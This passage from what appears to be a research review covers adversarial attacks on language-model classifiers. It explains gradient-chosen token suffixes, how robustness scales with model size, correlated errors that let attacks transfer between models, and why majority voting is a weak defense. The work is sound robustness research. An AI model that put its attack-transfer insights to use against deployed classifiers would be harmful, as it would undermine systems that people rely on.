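A classifier's size alone does not reliably predict how hard it is to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack uses the target's gradients to choose ten tokens and adds them to the end of the text. It resembles a universal trigger, except that the tokens are chosen separately for each text. On IMDB reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100%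 against the smallest Pythia classifier to less than 20% against the largest. On spam detection, however, the Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

Adversarial training helped classifiers of every size. Larger classifiers needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. The attacks added tokens and targeted each model directly, so the results don't show how size affects the transfer of word-replacement attacks. Howe and colleagues mention one earlier study in which larger models were somewhat more robust to a substitution-based attack.

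The prompted models in *SEP-Attack* differ from BERT in size as well as in how they learned the task. To separate these two differences, researchers could fine-tune Llama-3-8B on AG News and compare it with the same model when prompted. Both versions would have the same size, tokenization and pre-training, so if the same altered stories fooled the fine-tuned version much more often, the extra errors would have to come from fitting the dataset.

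### Shared errors between language models

If different language models tend to make the same mistakes on ordinary questions, a text that misleads one may well mislead another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards.

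| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers coincided, even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both erred. An attacker could therefore be using a near-copy of the target as a source model without knowing it.

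None of the questions were adversarial, and models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a fault. People, like models, are more likely to choose some wrong options than others. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two accurate models will both choose the right option and be marked wrong. Mistakes in the key would make accurate models' errors look more alike, just as texts whose correct label has changed make classifiers' weaknesses look more alike.

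Models' errors can become more correlated even as the models share fewer of them. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 40% of those, while two newer models are both wrong on 3% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. The older pair then shares a wrong answer on 4% of all questions, and the newer pair on only 2.4%. A newer model may therefore be harder to fool, but the texts that do fool it may be more likely to fool competing models too.

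Correlated errors also weaken the defense of taking a majority vote among several language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions, but there was no way to tell which one was right without the answer key.
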